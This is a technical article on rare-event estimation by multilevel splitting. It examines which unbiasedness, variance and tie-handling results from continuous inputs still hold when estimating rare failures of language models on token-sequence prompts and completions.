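# Rare-event estimation on text inputs: which results from continuous inputs fail and which survive

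## How splitting estimates a rare failure, and what changes when the input is text

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics and simulation that deals with probabilities too small to measure by counting. Civil engineers use it to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail in an earthquake, and telecommunications engineers use it to estimate how often a data buffer overflows. More recently, machine-learning researchers have applied it to neural networks, which run so often that even very unlikely failures can matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behavior with a probability of one in a million would occur thousands of times daily.

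Multilevel splitting, a standard method for estimating rare-event probabilities, expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities that each take only a modest number of samples to estimate. Researchers developed it largely on problems whose inputs are real numbers, such as the loads on a structure or the brightness of pixels. Text is instead a sequence of items from a finite list, with no values between them. Only some parts of splitting depend on continuity, so this section examines the procedure piece by piece, starting with the method it replaces.

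### What direct sampling costs

Direct sampling draws N independent inputs from the base distribution (the probability distribution over inputs under which the failure probability p is defined) and estimates p as the fraction that fail. Each draw fails with probability p, so the estimate has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. When p is small, the useful measure of error is the relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by p². For direct sampling, this is (1 − p)/(Np), or about 1/(Np).

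*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) shows that estimating a failure probability p by plain sampling, with relative error δ, takes N = 1/(pδ²) samples. At p = 10⁻⁹, a 10 percent error takes 10¹¹ samples. A run of a billion samples would contain one failure on average, and more than a third of such runs would contain none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that when p is well below 1/N, the estimate is almost always zero, so it can't be used to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

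Beck and Zuev stress that the accuracy of direct sampling does not depend on the number of input dimensions or on the shape of the failure region, which could even be a fractal. The derivation also doesn't require the inputs to be numbers, so direct sampling has the same strengths and weaknesses on text as on images. Researchers therefore use very large direct runs to obtain a reference probability, a trusted value for checking faster estimators.

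### The splitting procedure

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, introduces the idea with coins. Getting m heads in m flips is rare when m is large. But let F₁ be the event that the first flip is heads, F₂ that the first two are, and so on up to Fₘ. The events are nested, each inside the one before, and the rare probability factors exactly:

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

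Every factor is one half, and the product is 1/2ᵐ. The example happens to be discrete, and the factorization does not mind.

In a realistic problem, nobody knows the right chain of events beforehand. Splitting builds one from a score, a number that measures how close an input is to the rare event. A level is a threshold on the score, and raising it defines rarer and rarer events. The algorithm keeps N samples, called particles, and proceeds as follows.

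1. Draw N particles from the base distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the level so that a chosen fraction of the particles, usually the best tenth, lies above it.
3. Discard the particles below the level. The surviving fraction estimates the probability of reaching this level given the previous one.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are N particles again.
5. Move each copy: apply a random rule, the move or kernel, that changes the particle into a new one without letting its score drop below the level.
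6. Go back to step 2 with the moved particles. Stop when the level reaches the failure threshold, and multiply all the surviving fractions together.

If a tenth survives at each of L levels and a fraction f of the final population fails, the estimate is 0.1ᴸ × f.

Most of the difficulty is in step 5. Step 4 leaves a population of duplicates, which carry no new information about the inputs above the level. The move has to make the duplicates different while keeping them a fair sample of those inputs. A move is called invariant if it leaves the base distribution, conditional on being above the level, unchanged. The usual method is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It proposes a random change to the particle, compares the probabilities of the old and new versions under the base distribution, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that guarantees invariance. It always rejects a proposal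 that falls below the level, leaving the particle unchanged.

Invariance alone does not make a move useful, since a move that never changes anything is invariant. A useful move must also mix well, meaning that repeating it quickly makes a particle independent of its starting point. Zuev describes a trade-off in proposal size for real-valued inputs. Large proposals mostly land below the level, so the particles stay where they are, while small ones usually succeed but leave each particle close to where it began. He reports that choosing the size so that 30 to 50 percent of proposals succeed is near-optimal.

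A rough calculation shows how much splitting can reduce the error. If the particles at every level were independent draws, each factor would be a direct-sampling estimate of a probability of one tenth, with relative variance 9/N. For independent factors, these small variances approximately add. At p = 10⁻⁹ there are nine factors, so the total relative variance is about 81/N, compared with 10⁹/N for direct sampling with N draws. Moved copies are never quite independent, so the true error is larger, by an amount that depends on how well the moves mix.

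In Zuev's worked example, the probability that two standard Gaussian variables sum to more than about 9 is known to be 10⁻¹⁰. Splitting with 1,000 particles per level used nine levels and 9,100 samples, and gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is 58% too high but has the right order of magnitude, whereas direct sampling with the same number of samples would have returned zero. Zuev also tested a version with a thousand variables. Averaged over 100 runs, the splitting estimates were close to the true probabilities, while direct sampling with the same number of samples began to become unreliable for probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

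Engineers following Siu-Kui Au and James Beck call this method subset simulation, and statisticians call it adaptive multilevel splitting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as the same method.

An older variant of splitting also matters for text. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) traces it to Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris, who in 1951 simulated particles passing through matter and split a particle in two whenever it entered a more important region. The paper studies processes that unfold in time, such as the length of a queue. Whenever a simulated path first reaches a new threshold, the algorithm splits it into several copies, and each copy continues with fresh randomness. This version has no step 5, because the copies diverge during the rest of the simulation. Making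 too many copies causes the amount of computation to explode, and making too few loses the advantage over direct sampling. For the class of models the paper analyzes, it is best to make just enough copies that, on average, one reaches the next threshold.

### Splitting on images

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to neural networks. It estimated the fraction of small changes to an image that make a classifier get it wrong, whereas earlier work on robustness mostly tested whether any such change existed.

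Each sample from their base distribution is a correctly classified image with every pixel shifted by a random amount, uniform within a limit ε. The score is the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right one, where logits are the raw numbers the network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. The score is negative while the classifier is right, and the failure threshold is zero.

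The algorithm moved each particle using random-walk Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes adding a small random vector to the whole image. It aimed for an acceptance rate of about 0.234, halving a particle's step size when the rate was lower and increasing it by 2 percent when the rate was higher. This tuning relies on continuity because it assumes that a step can always be made smaller and that sufficiently small steps will mostly stay above the level.

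Webb and colleagues checked the splitting estimates against direct sampling wherever direct sampling was feasible. On a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, they tested 500 properties, of which 172 could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while direct sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed the eight rarest. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), they compared against 5 × 10⁹ direct samples, and on CIFAR-100, with a much larger network, against 5 × 10⁶. The two methods agreed closely where both produced estimates, and the splitting estimates varied little over 30 repeated runs.

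Below that range, the evidence is weaker. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated estimates as zero only below e⁻²⁵⁰, roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Direct sampling cannot confirm a probability that small, and their closest comparisons on the collision network kept only properties with probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The evidence for rarer events is indirect, namely that estimates stabilized as the number of moves per level grew. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input dimensions as MNIST, needed more moves for similar accuracy, and rarer events needed more than common ones. Webb and colleagues also note that the theorem showing the method is unbiased assumes perfect sampling at every level and a score with a continuous distribution, which rules out ties (score values with positive probability, which several independent particles can share).

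The moves also account for most of the computation. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per level, one of their typical settings, each level takes ten million evaluations of the network. For an event of probability 10⁻⁵, the total is more than a direct estimate with a 10 percent error would need. Splitting at these settings saves computation only for rarer events, because each additional level adds ten million evaluations to splitting but multiplies the number needed for direct sampling by ten.

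### Tokens and how models produce them

A language model's prompt and its answer are both sequences of tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. The small models in Wu and Hilton's study have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

Generation is autoregressive, which means that the model produces one token at a time and each depends on everything before it. At every position the model computes a logit for each item in the vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities. Some rule then picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole completion as the product of these steps:

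P(completion | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The rule for picking each token matters for what follows. One rule draws the token at random according to its probability. Another, argmax decoding (or sampling at temperature 0), always takes the token with the largest logit. Argmax decoding makes the model a deterministic function, so the same prompt always yields the same answer.

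### Random prompts and random completions

"The probability that a language model fails" can therefore mean two different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In the random-prompt problem, only the input is random. Wu and Hilton draw a prompt from a specified distribution, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters, run the model with argmax decoding, and ask how often the next token is a particular unlikely one. This is the closest text counterpart to the image experiments, which Wu and Hilton cite as a precedent. The prompt replaces the perturbed image, and the natural score is again a difference of logits, the target token's minus the largest of the others. Parulekar and Liu (2026) define the problem the same way in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They do run adaptive multilevel splitting, but on the model's internal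 activations, which are vectors of real numbers. Because the activations are a continuous substitute for the text, success with them doesn't show whether splitting would work on the tokens.

In the random-completion problem, the prompt is fixed and the answer is random, so the base distribution is the model's own distribution over answers to that prompt. Dorman and colleagues ask how often a small model that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read. Liu and colleagues ask, among other things, how often a model continues a story in a toxic way. Dorman and colleagues distinguish their problem from Wu and Hilton's, which they describe as the limited setting of a single rare token under varying prompts.

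Depending on the problem, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is a share of prompts or a share of answers to a single prompt. Neither probability can be worked out from the other. With a fixed prompt and argmax decoding, the probability of failure is either zero or one. In ordinary use, both the prompt and the answer are random, since people type different things and most services sample their answers.

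A splitting algorithm can also use different moves in the two problems. Wu and Hilton draw each token of the prompt independently, so replacing one token changes the prompt's probability by a simple ratio, which Metropolis–Hastings can use. The standard move in engineering requires this independence, which Zuev calls crucial. The tokens of a completion are not independent. By the product formula, replacing a token in the middle also changes the probability of every later token, often to a tiny value because the old ending no longer fits.

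With random completions, an algorithm can cut the text at some point and let the model write a new ending, as Dorman and colleagues do. The new ending fits because the model generates it from the text before the cut. An algorithm can also copy promising texts while they are still unfinished and let the model continue each copy, as Liu and colleagues do. This is the splitting method of Glasserman and colleagues, applied to unfinished text instead of a partly simulated queue, and it requires no editing of text. It does require random decoding, because under argmax all copies of an unfinished answer would end identically. Success on completions is therefore rather weak evidence that splitting works on random prompts, where the algorithm has to alter finished token sequences.

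### Where text might break the method

Five features of text look likely to cause trouble. A pixel can change by a thousandth of its range, but a token can only be replaced by a different token, so the move may have no small steps to fall back on when large ones fail. Wu and Hilton's vocabulary allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ sequences of ten tokens, and a population of a few thousand particles may never come near the ones that fail. Scores may jump when a single word changes, so that a particle close to failure has hardly any neighbors that are also close. The same visible text can be tokenized (cut into tokens) in more than one way, so a move may lead to token sequences that no ordinary input would produce. Texts also vary in length, whereas a random walk on images always has the same number of pixels to change.

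## Theorems: which error bounds assume continuity

A theorem about splitting carries over to text if its assumptions hold for a finite set of token sequences. Such a set has a probability distribution and can have a score, but it has no probability density and no arbitrarily small steps. Every score on it also has ties, because the score can take only finitely many values. Several of the main theorems don't need a density, small steps or a score without ties, but others fail without them.

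### Why fixed levels give an unbiased estimate

If the user fixes the levels before the run and every move is invariant, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly p for any number of particles. *Genealogical particle analysis of rare events* proves this for Feynman–Kac particle models, a general class of algorithms that repeatedly weight, copy and move a population. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) points out that fixed-level splitting belongs to that class.

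The estimate of p is unbiased because copying and moving the particles preserve the expected weight above each level. Each of the N initial particles starts with weight 1/N, so the expected weight in any set A of inputs equals the base probability of A. When a fraction R of the particles survives a level, the algorithm copies survivors until there are N particles again and multiplies every weight by R. Each survivor leaves 1/R copies on average, so its copies together carry, on average, the weight it had before. After the first level, the expected weight in A is therefore the base probability of the part of A above that level. An invariant move leaves this unchanged, because a rule that preserves the conditional distribution also preserves any multiple of it. The same argument applies at every later level, so the total weight above the last level, which is the estimate, has expected value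 p.

The argument only adds up averages, so it holds even when copies resemble one another or the moves mix badly. It requires a base distribution, a score and an invariant move, all of which token sequences can have. Glasserman and colleagues obtain the same result for processes that split as they run, and their examples include queue lengths, which are whole numbers.

Unbiasedness is a weak guarantee, however, because splitting is unbiased even with a move that never changes anything. At p = 10⁻⁹ with 1,000 particles, about one run in a million would start with a failing input. Those runs would return about 1/1,000 on average and all the others would return zero, which makes the overall mean correct. The unbiasedness theorem holds in full for text, but the usefulness of an estimate depends on its variance.

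### The variance, with ideal moves and real ones

An ideal move turns each copy into a fresh, independent draw from the conditional distribution at its level. Write p_k for the probability of reaching level k from level k − 1. With ideal moves, the surviving fraction at level k has mean p_k and variance p_k(1 − p_k)/N, independently of the other levels. The second moments of independent factors multiply, which gives

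relative variance = Π (1 + (1 − p_k)/(N p_k)) − 1 ≈ (1/N) Σ (1 − p_k)/p_k

where the product and the sum run over all levels. For nine levels of one tenth and 1,000 particles, the exact value is 0.084 and the approximation is 0.081. There is also a central limit theorem: as N grows, √N × (estimate − p)/p approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance Σ (1 − p_k)/p_k. Nothing here depends on the kind of input, since the calculation only involves counting survivors.

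Real moves are never ideal. The central limit theorem in *Genealogical particle analysis of rare events* doesn't require them to be, but its variance is larger, and for splitting the extra part has a fairly simple form. Consider an input x above level k. Let m_k(x) be the probability that a single copy starting at x, changed by the algorithm's actual moves, passes all the remaining levels. Ideal moves erase the starting point, so m_k is the same for every x. Under real moves some survivors have better prospects than others. If the algorithm draws all N copies at random from the survivors, level k contributes

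(1 − p_k)/p_k + v_k/p_k

to N times the relative variance, where v_k is the relative variance of m_k among inputs above level k.

The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose that only 1 percent of the inputs above some level lie in a region from which failure is reachable, and that the moves never cross into this region. Then v_k is 99. If p_k is one tenth, this level's contribution rises from 9 to 999, and at 1,000 particles the typical error is as large as p itself. The central limit theorem still holds, but the variance is so large that the estimate is nearly worthless. This could happen with images too, but it is more likely with text because text lacks small steps.

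Walter (2015) notes in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* that, for a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when the levels are placed so that all the conditional probabilities are equal. Using more and closer levels lowers the sum toward ln(1/p). At p = 10⁻⁹ this limit is about 20.7, compared with a sum of 81 for nine levels that each have a conditional probability of 1/10. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2022) give this limit as the best that splitting can achieve in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*.

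A score with few values may not allow such levels. If a judge model grades answers from 1 to 10, and only one in a thousand answers graded 9 or higher gets a 10, no level fits between 9 and 10, so that step alone contributes 999 to the sum. The variance formula still holds for such a score, but the user can no longer make the result small by choosing good levels.

### A bound for a finite number of particles

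A central limit theorem describes what happens as N grows and guarantees nothing at N = 1,000. Bounds that hold for every N need a stronger condition on the moves. Suppose that after the moves at each level, whatever input a particle started from, no set of inputs is more than 1/ε times as likely as it would be under the conditional distribution. The number ε lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for ideal moves. It then follows that

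relative variance ≤ Π (1 + (1/(ε p_k) − 1)/N) − 1

again assuming that the algorithm draws all N copies at random from the survivors. The proof finds the second moment of the estimate by following pairs of particles back through their ancestors. At each level the two have the same ancestor with probability 1/N, and a shared ancestor multiplies the second moment by at most 1/(ε p_k).

With nine levels of probability one tenth each and 1,000 particles, ε = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.185, about twice the ideal value. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 509, too large to be a useful guarantee, and reducing it to 0.094 takes 100,000 particles.

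On a finite set, this condition holds with ε approaching 1 as the number of moves grows, provided that repeated moves can lead from any input above the level to any other and a move sometimes leaves the input unchanged. On continuous inputs, Metropolis–Hastings never satisfies the condition if it has some chance of rejecting every proposal. The particle then has a positive probability of staying exactly at its starting point, whereas the conditional distribution gives any single point a probability of zero. Proofs for continuous inputs therefore need a weaker condition.

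The advantage is mostly theoretical. Suppose prompts consist of ten uniformly random tokens from Wu and Hilton's vocabulary of 48,262. Above a level that a tenth of prompts reach, each prompt has a conditional probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If the algorithm rejects 90 percent of proposals, the chance that it has never left the starting prompt takes about 1,000 moves to fall that low. This is a minimum, and mixing could take far longer. If the moves cannot cross between two parts of the level, ε never exceeds the smaller part's share, however many moves there are. In the example with the 1 percent region, ε is at most 0.01, and the bound gives the same 999 as before.

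Bernard and colleagues prove a different kind of bound, which does depend on continuity. After n evaluations of the score, their algorithm returns an interval that is certain to contain p, provided the probabilities of the cubes it uses are known. The inputs must fill a d-dimensional cube and have a bounded density. The score must be Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two inputs differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. It must also be near the failure threshold for only a small fraction of inputs.

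The algorithm evaluates the score at the center of a small cube with side length s. If the score exceeds the threshold by more than Ls/2, every input in the cube fails, and if it is below the threshold by more than Ls/2, none does. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the cube into smaller ones and repeats the test. One evaluation can therefore classify every input in a cube, which is impossible when changing one token can change the score by any amount.

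This is the bound that most clearly fails on text, but losing it matters little in practice because it is also useless for images. When d is at least 2, the width of the interval shrinks like n^(−1/(d−1)), and Bernard and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can achieve a better rate under the same assumptions. For a handwritten-digit image with 784 pixels, halving the guaranteed width would take 2⁷⁸³ times as many evaluations.

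### Levels chosen during the run

When an algorithm sets its levels from the particles' scores, those scores determine both the level and the surviving fraction, so the bookkeeping argument does not apply directly.

The resulting bias depends on which particle's score the algorithm uses as the level. Suppose the moves are ideal, there are no ties, and the algorithm keeps a fraction ρ of its N particles at each level. If it sets the level at the best discarded score, the estimate is unbiased. If it sets the level at the worst surviving score, each intermediate level inflates the expected estimate by a factor of ρN/(ρN − 1), because the particle that defines the level sits exactly on it but the algorithm treats that particle as a random draw from above it.

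With 1,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 100/99 per level, which inflates the estimate by about 9 percent over nine levels. The standard error is about 29 percent. The bias shrinks like 1/N and the standard error like 1/√N, so the bias becomes smaller relative to the standard error as N grows. The pseudocode of Webb and colleagues uses the worst surviving score. With the 10,000 particles they typically used, keeping a tenth at each level would inflate the estimate by only 0.1 percent per level.

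With ideal moves, the unbiased version of adaptive multilevel splitting has no bias for any population size N or any number of particles removed per step. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015) prove in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that, under the same condition, the estimate becomes normally distributed as N grows. When the moves are imperfect, the bias has no such simple formula, but it should still be of order 1/N, as it usually is for smooth functions of sample averages.

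*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* proves that, as N grows, the adaptive method's estimate converges to p and becomes as precise as one from the best-placed fixed levels. Placing levels optimally requires control over the conditional probabilities, and ties in the score limit that control. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* treats the adaptive algorithm as the limit of fixed-level algorithms with closer and closer levels, and one of its lemmas assumes that the probability of exceeding a level changes continuously with the level. On a finite set this probability falls in jumps, but the difference is negligible if each jump removes only a tiny share of the remaining probability.

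Large jumps can keep an adaptive algorithm from finishing. Webb and colleagues' rule sets the next level to the score of the particle at the top-tenth mark and keeps every particle at or above it. Suppose the score has just two values, and 5 percent of inputs have the higher one, which counts as failure. With 1,000 particles, about 50 have the higher value, so the particle at the top-tenth mark has the lower one. The level stays where it was, all the particles survive, and the factor for this round is 1. The algorithm then moves the particles and tries again, but it can finish only in a round where at least 100 particles have the higher value, which is so unlikely that it would practically never finish. If it did, it would report at least 0.1 instead of 0.05. Webb and colleagues' logit score avoids this problem on images, but the same code with a judge's grades might not. Walter cites earlier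 work in which adaptive splitting on discrete problems stopped at an intermediate level or returned zero.

### An exact result for partly generated text

Adaptive levels need not cause bias for processes that unfold step by step. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that the method that copies partly simulated paths gives an unbiased estimate for any score, any number of paths and any minimum number of paths removed per step. The theorem holds on a very general class of spaces, including every finite or countable set.

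Random completions fit this framework. The state is the text so far, and the next step is the next token. The score must be computable on unfinished text, and a path's score is the highest value it reaches. Every failing completion must exceed the final level at some point. The theorem does not cover algorithms that edit finished prompts with Metropolis–Hastings, which Bréhier and colleagues place in a separate "static" setting.

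Their experiments also show that averaging a modest number of runs can give a poor estimate even when the estimator is unbiased. They simulated a point moving randomly in a two-dimensional landscape, where two channels connect two valleys, and estimated the probability that it reaches one valley before returning to the other. Each run used 100 paths, and they made six million runs for each of three scores. In the rarest case they tabulate, with horizontal position as the score, the estimates averaged 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Without the 100 largest estimates, the average drops to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so 100 runs out of six million supplied about three quarters of the total. When the score was the distance from the first valley, removing the 100 largest lowered the average only from 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

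With a thousand runs of the first score, a user would probably get consistent estimates that were several times too low. The spread between runs would look small because the runs that make it large would be missing. Researchers call this apparent bias. For an even rarer event, the confidence intervals of the three scores still did not overlap after six million runs. Comparing several scores, as Bréhier and colleagues recommend, is a sensible check for text too, because by the theorem they should all give the same average.

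*Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Gozzo, 2025), which applies the method to option prices, gives a range for the error of the version that removes one path at a time. Depending on the score, the relative variance for large N lies between ln(1/p)/N and 2(1 − p)/(Np). The upper end is twice the relative variance of direct sampling with N draws, so a badly chosen score can make splitting worse than direct sampling. The range relies on regularity assumptions, including a continuous score, so it does not automatically apply to text.

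### The last-particle algorithm

At each step, the version of adaptive splitting with the lowest variance replaces only the lowest-scoring particle, using a new draw from the inputs above that score. It stops when all N particles have passed the failure threshold. If this takes M steps, the estimated failure probability is (1 − 1/N)^M.

When the score has a continuous distribution and the moves are ideal, the total number of replacements M is Poisson with mean N ln(1/p). If a single particle is repeatedly replaced with a draw from above its current score, each replacement multiplies the probability of exceeding the current score by a random number uniform between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of a uniform number is exponential with mean 1, so the replacements form a Poisson process with rate 1 on the scale t = −ln P(score > level). The failure threshold lies at t = ln(1/p), so the mean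 number of replacements is ln(1/p) for one particle and N ln(1/p) for N particles. Walter credits Simonnet, Guyader and others with this result.

The error formula follows immediately. For a Poisson variable M with mean λ, the average of s^M is exp(λ(s − 1)). Setting s = 1 − 1/N gives an average estimate of exactly p, and setting s = (1 − 1/N)² gives

relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1

At p = 10⁻⁹ with N = 1,000 particles, the last-particle algorithm has a relative variance of 0.021, a quarter of the 0.084 from using nine levels with conditional probability one tenth each. But it also makes more replacements, about 20.7N compared with 8.1N. At equal numbers of replacements, its variance is about a third lower. Because the distribution of M, the number of replacements, is known, the algorithm also yields confidence intervals that are valid at finite N.

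However, N must be large compared with ln(1/p). Bréhier and colleagues describe the limit in which both grow together, where the ratio of the estimate to p follows a log-normal distribution. With 20 particles at p = 10⁻⁹, the median estimate under this approximation is about 60 percent of the true value, even though the mean is correct.

### How ties break it

The Poisson result requires a continuous score. Suppose we use 100 particles to estimate the probability of scoring 1, where the score is either 0 or 1 and the true probability of a 1 is 0.1. At the start, about 90 particles score 0 and 10 score 1. With a continuous score, reaching an event of probability 0.1 takes an average of 100 × ln 10 ≈ 230 steps, and the resulting estimate, 0.99²³⁰, is close to the true value of 0.1.

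With the two-valued score, the number of steps depends on whether a replacement must score higher than the particle it replaces or may have the same score, a choice that makes no difference in the continuous case. If it must score higher, every step turns a 0 into a 1, so the algorithm finishes after about 90 steps and returns 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40. If it may have the same score, nine out of ten replacements are 0 again, so each of the 90 particles that start at 0 takes about ten attempts, and the algorithm returns 0.99⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001 after about 900 steps. The first estimate is far too high and the second is far too low. Adding particles doesn't help, since the estimates converge to e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.41 and e^(−9) ≈ 0.0001 as N grows.

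Removing all the tied particles together solves the problem. One step removes the 90 zeros and leaves 10 of the 100 particles, so the estimate is 10/100 = 0.1.

Walter derives general corrections from this. He sorts the scores of all the replaced particles and lets r be the number of times a particular value occurs.

- If replacements must exceed the old score, each value contributes a factor of 1 − r/N. In the example r is about 90, and the factor is 0.1.
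- If replacements may equal the old score, each value contributes (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r). With r about 900, this is 99/999, or 0.099.
- Alternatively, the algorithm can attach a random number between 0 and 1 to each draw as a tie-breaker and count a replacement at the same score only if the tie-breaker rises. The count is then exactly Poisson again, and the original formulas apply.

All three corrected estimates are unbiased with ideal moves, and they equal the original estimate when the score has no ties. Walter tested them on a simulated diffusion with one large tie, where the true probability was about 0.068. Over 10,000 runs with 300 particles, each corrected estimate averaged 0.068, while the uncorrected formula gave clearly wrong values under both replacement rules. The rule that allows a replacement to equal the old score took about 276 more steps per run than the other rule.

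Algorithms that copy paths can produce equal scores in another way, even when the underlying process is continuous in space. A new path shares its beginning with its parent, so the two have the same score if the parent reached its highest score exactly where the copy branches off and the copy never does better. Bréhier and colleagues therefore remove every path at or below the level and multiply the weights by the fraction that actually remains. They also restart copies from the first point strictly above the level, since restarting from a point exactly on it causes bias.

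To show what goes wrong otherwise, they ran two faulty versions on a random walk for which the correct algorithm gives a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. One always removed exactly one path, even when several were tied, and averaged 1.4 × 10⁻¹², nearly a hundred times too low. The other also allowed copies to restart from points exactly on the level, and averaged 6 × 10⁻¹¹, half the true value. Gozzo's published pseudocode appears to share the features of this second version, although the paper describes the estimator as unbiased.

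In Bréhier and colleagues' example, the error disappears as the time step shrinks, because equal scores become rarer. A language model's step cannot be shorter than one token, so the same fix is unavailable. Copied completions will often score no higher than the score they inherited, so in practice the algorithm must handle equal scores correctly on text.

### When ties matter on text

For editing algorithms on random prompts, the error depends on how much probability each tied value holds. Let q be the share of inputs with a given score among all inputs that score at least that much. With a continuous score, the algorithm would take −N ln(1 − q) steps to pass this much probability. With ties, the uncorrected algorithm takes Nq or Nq/(1 − q) steps, depending on its replacement rule. For small q, each value changes the estimate by a factor of about 1 ± q²/2. Over all values, these factors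 multiply to an error of roughly (q/2) ln(1/p) in the natural log of the estimate. At p = 10⁻⁹, the estimate is off by about 1 percent when q = 0.001 and by about a factor of three when q = 0.1.

Long random prompts are far below this range under a logit score. With ten uniform tokens from Wu and Hilton's vocabulary and p = 10⁻⁹, a single prompt makes up about 10⁻³⁸ of the inputs near the threshold. Different prompts almost never have exactly the same logit difference, so the Poisson result, though strictly false, is accurate for every practical purpose. Prompts of one or two tokens are different, because only a handful of inputs may remain near a rare event.

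The number format can reintroduce ties. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that has only 128 values between 8 and 16. If a program reads the logits in this format, many prompts will share a score. Computing the final logits and their difference in 32-bit precision largely avoids these ties.

Coarse scores, such as grades from a judge model, counts of banned words and pass-or-fail checks, bring back the full problem because they assign a large share of inputs to each value. Walter's corrections keep the estimate valid but don't remove the inefficiency. For example, suppose again that a judge gives its top grade to one in a thousand of the answers graded 9 or higher, and that there are 1,000 particles. If replacements may equal the old score, passing this step takes about 999,000 draws. If they must exceed it, no particle has the top grade in 37 percent of runs, and the estimate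 is then zero. When only one particle has the top grade, all the others become copies of it, and the moves have to restore the variety of the whole population. Under either rule, this step takes as much computation as direct sampling, because the score doesn't distinguish which answers graded 9 are closer to a 10.

The table lists each result with the assumption that matters most for text.

| Result | Main assumption | Status on token sequences |
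|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels give an unbiased estimate | Invariant moves | Holds exactly, even with poor mixing |
| Central limit theorem for fixed levels | Large N | Holds; poor mixing can make the variance very large |
| Relative variance of about (1/N) Σ (1 − p_k)/p_k | Ideal moves | Formula holds; real moves add to it, on images too |
| Variance bound for every N | Moves forget their starting point | Possible on a finite set if moves connect the whole level; may take too many moves |
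| Adaptive levels are unbiased for step-by-step processes | Fresh continuation of copied paths; all equal scores removed together | Holds for completions; does not cover edited prompts |
| Adaptive levels match the best fixed levels for large N | Probability changes continuously with the level | Nearly holds for fine scores; can fail for coarse ones |
| Last-particle count is Poisson; relative variance p^(−1/N) − 1 | Ideal moves and no ties | Nearly exact for long prompts with logit scores; coarse scores need Walter's corrections |
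| Guaranteed interval around p | Lipschitz score and bounded density | Fails; of no practical use for images either |

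## Theory: distance and small steps between token sequences

When too many moves fail on real-valued inputs, the usual remedy is to make the moves smaller. This works only if there are inputs arbitrarily close to the current one with nearly the same score. Distance between token sequences is much coarser. It is the number of positions at which two sequences differ (the Hamming distance), so two different sequences are always at least one apart.

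### What a small step does for real-valued inputs

Suppose that under the base distribution the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables. A convenient move is

x′ = √(1 − b²) x + b × noise

where the noise is a fresh vector of standard Gaussians and b is a number between 0 and 1. The variance of each coordinate stays at (1 − b²) + b² = 1, so x′ has the same distribution as x. The move is also symmetric, in that going from x to x′ is exactly as common as going from x′ to x. Metropolis–Hastings therefore never rejects a proposal because of the base distribution. It rejects only proposals that fall below the level.

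As b shrinks, x′ approaches x. If the score is continuous and x scores strictly above the level, x′ almost certainly does too once b is small enough, so the acceptance rate tends to one. For example, suppose the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, scaled to have variance 1, and the level is 6, which a random input exceeds with probability 10⁻⁹. For a particle drawn from above this level, the acceptance rate is about 10 percent at b = 0.5, 76 percent at b = 0.1 and 98 percent at b = 0.01.

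Small steps make high acceptance possible, but they slow mixing. Even with no rejections, the correlation between a particle and its starting point takes about 2/b² steps to fall to 0.37, which is 200 steps at b = 0.1 and 20,000 at b = 0.01. Continuity guarantees that some step size gives high acceptance, but not that mixing is fast.

### The smallest change is one token

When tokens are independent, the counterpart of the Gaussian move is to pick a position at random and redraw its token from the base distribution. Like the Gaussian move, this preserves the base distribution and fails only when the new sequence falls below the level, but it lacks the parameter b. For a given sequence, the score and the level determine what share of one-token changes succeed. If that share is 2 percent, no smaller change is available to raise it.

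Restricting replacements to similar tokens, such as synonyms, may raise the acceptance rate. But even the most similar token changes the score by some fixed amount, and the restriction removes routes between sequences. An algorithm can also raise its apparent acceptance rate by proposing no change most of the time, but this only slows it down.

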